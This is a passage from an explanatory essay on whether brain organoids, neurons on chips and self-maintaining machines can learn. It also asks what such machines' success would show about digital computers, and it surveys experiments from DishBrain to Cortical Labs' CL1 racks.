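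In 2024, Vincent Strong and colleagues at the University of Reading connected a hydrogel, a water-filled polymer with no cells in it, to a similar game of Pong. Its performance improved with practice, apparently because charged particles moved through the gel and stayed near where they ended up. A material that keeps some trace of past stimulation can therefore "learn" Pong in the sense of getting better at it, so improvement alone does not show that a system has any special ability of the brain.

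Living neurons may still be able to learn from less practice than current AI needs. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares DishBrain cultures with deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial network learns by trial and error. An earlier preprint by the same researchers reported that the cultures learned faster when both had the same small amount of play. But this kind of algorithm is known for learning slowly at first. Since 2015, it has been able to play Pong better than people after millions of frames of practice, and nothing suggests that a culture would come close to that level.

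### Organoids that balance a pole

An organoid is a clump of tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. A brain organoid is smaller than a peppercorn but can contain several million neurons. In the 2024 preprint *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues used organoids from mouse cells to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart, a task like balancing a ruler upright on one's palm.

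Electrical pulses represented the angle of the pole, and the organoid's spikes determined how hard to push the cart. An attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees. If the average of the last five attempts was worse than the average of the last twenty, the organoid received a training signal, a rapid series of pulses to a few of its neurons. In the adaptive condition, a reinforcement-learning program chose which neurons to stimulate based on what had helped before.

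| Training signal | 15-minute cycles | Cycles with proficient play | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 3 | 2.3% |
| Random neurons | 68 | 3 | 4.4% |
| Neurons chosen by the program | 92 | 21 | 22.8% |

The organoid counted as proficient if it reached a level that the best random controller reached only 1% of the time. UC Santa Cruz's announcement of the published study, *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), gives success rates of 46% for adaptive training and 4.5% for random training. The two figures are not quite comparable, since University of California's *Organoid Training System and Methods* attributes the rate above 45% to experiments that used adaptive training continuously, and gives 23% for those that alternated it with the other conditions.

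After a 45-minute rest, the organoids had lost what they had learned. David Haussler, one of the researchers, suspects that lasting learning will require organoids with several brain regions. These organoids had no dopamine neurons, for example. The program that chose the training signals stored what had worked, so an ordinary computer did part of the learning. The task is also easy for computers. In 1983, Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson solved it with two simulated neuron-like units.

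Other systems train a computer program to interpret the tissue's responses instead of trying to teach the tissue. Brainoware, which Feng Guo's group at Indiana University described in 2023, does this by sending signals into a human brain organoid. According to *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, researchers have used it to recognise speech and predict the output of equations. In the speech test, it identified which of eight people was speaking about 78% of the time. The organoid acts as a complicated filter that makes differences between voices easier for the program to detect. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* uses a similar method for touch and states that the study was not a direct test of whether organoids learn.

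### A server rack of living cells

Cortical Labs now sells the CL1, a computer with living neurons. In February 2026, the company released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing the 1993 shooting game Doom, though not very well, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip*. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the neurons worked with a standard learning algorithm, and that the combination did better than the algorithm alone. So the cells helped, but they might have been learning or only doing the kind of filtering that Brainoware relies on.

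In August, the company presented a rack of 20 CL1s together with DayOne, a data-centre operator, and NUS Medicine (2026), the medical school of the National University of Singapore. The rack contains about 16 million neurons, according to IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026). TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* reports plans for 120 units in Melbourne and as many as 1,000 in Singapore. At 800,000 neurons each, 1,000 units would have about 1% as many neurons as one human brain, divided among 1,000 separate dishes.

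Cortical Labs advertises low energy use as a main advantage. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) gives the company's figures of about 25 watts for each CL1 unit and 800 to 1,000 watts for a full rack, but notes that the announcement contained none. At 25 watts for 800,000 neurons, a CL1 uses about 130,000 times as much power per neuron as a brain, presumably because most of it goes to electronics and life support. A full rack draws about as much power as one B200. Low power use is an advantage only if the neurons do comparable work, and their performance so far, in a video game, has been poor.

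The cells live for up to six months, and what they have learned is lost when they die. Nobody can copy a trained culture to another dish the way an engineer copies a network's weights. Living neurons might learn from less data, but without the advantages of copying and pooling what they learn.

Researchers including Nasuto have also built a wheeled robot controlled by rat neurons cultured in a dish, which received signals from the robot's sensors. The robot showed no sign of agency or understanding, and Bishop and Nasuto conclude that living tissue is not enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. They may be right, but the robot is weak evidence, because the culture also had far fewer neurons than a rat's brain and none of its structure. Either difference could explain the result.

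*Non-genetic neuromodulation with graphene optoelectronic actuators* describes a four-legged robot connected to a human brain organoid. When the robot's sensor detects an obstacle about 25 centimetres away, a computer shines a preset pattern of light on the organoid, whose activity is meant to guide the robot's response. The sensor and computer recognise the obstacle before the organoid is stimulated, so the organoid performs only a small part of the task.

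### Machines that maintain themselves

Bishop and Nasuto argue that ordinary computers lack a metabolism. An animal will die if it does not eat, so hunger matters to the animal itself, while a robot's low battery matters only to its owner. They draw on the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who holds that an internal state represents something correctly if acting on it helps the system keep itself going. A machine with a metabolism would then have its own standard of right and wrong answers, and nobody outside would have to interpret its states.

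Besides finding a power supply, the machine would have to make and repair its own parts, including the parts that do the repairing. In the 1970s, the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti designed a minimal system of this kind on paper, called the chemoton. It has three parts that each depend on the other two: a cycle of chemical reactions that turns food into building materials, a molecule that copies itself from those materials, and a membrane that grows from them and holds everything together.

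Engineers have built pieces of such a machine. In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter made small robots that returned to their hutch to recharge. EcoBot-III, built in Bristol in 2010, ran for up to a week on electricity generated by bacteria that digested its food. In 2025, Philippe Wyder and colleagues at Columbia University demonstrated bar-shaped robots that join up into larger ones and absorb spare bars. One pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra bar, used it as a walking stick and went downhill about two-thirds faster. But people had made all the bars, including their motors and batteries. RepRap, a 3D printer designed to reproduce itself, can print only about half of its parts, not counting the nuts and bolts.

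Biologists have come closer by starting with living cells. In 2016, a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes that feeds, repairs itself and divides. But they had to put its synthetic DNA into an existing cell, so they simplified a self-maintaining system rather than building one from scratch.

We have little reason to expect self-maintenance to make a machine more intelligent. *From Maps to Metabolism* describes *Stentor*, a single-celled organism that contracts when something taps it, but less often after repeated taps. It learns by chemically altering its receptors, and its daughter cells can inherit the change. This shows that learning can be part of a cell's metabolism, but not that learning requires one, since a simulated unit that weakens its connection after each tap would also respond less and less. The Venter Institute's bacterium maintains itself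 but cannot multiply 23 by 68, which a laptop can do without maintaining itself. A metabolism might be more useful to a machine that had to work for decades without help, such as a probe on another planet.

### Would it still be a computer?

Suppose one of these machines eventually matched a person at everything from mathematics to running a household. A robot with a digital controller is a computer with sensors and motors, so its success would support the simulation claim. Success by a digital spiking chip like Loihi would also support it, because a laptop with enough memory could reproduce all the chip's spikes, only more slowly. An analog chip would be computing in the wider sense that includes slide rules. A digital computer could probably approximate it too, since the chip's noise limits how much precision it can use.

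A machine that depended on living neurons would show only that an artefact can match a brain. This would still satisfy the compensation claim, but it would be much less surprising, because everyone already agrees that human neurons can produce human intelligence. The more closely the machine resembled a brain, the less its success would tell us about computers. Such a machine would also raise ethical problems. Haussler says his group does not aim to replace computers with brain tissue, and that doing so would be a serious ethical issue, especially with human organoids.

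Researchers could test whether the living part of a hybrid machine is essential by replacing it with a program. They would record how the cultured neurons respond to many patterns of stimulation, and how those responses change with experience, then train the program to respond in the same way. If the machine performed just as well with the program, the neurons would have contributed nothing that a computer could not. If it performed worse however accurate the program became, that would be some of the first experimental evidence against the simulation claim. Neurons on a chip suit this test because every signal to and from them already passes through a computer.
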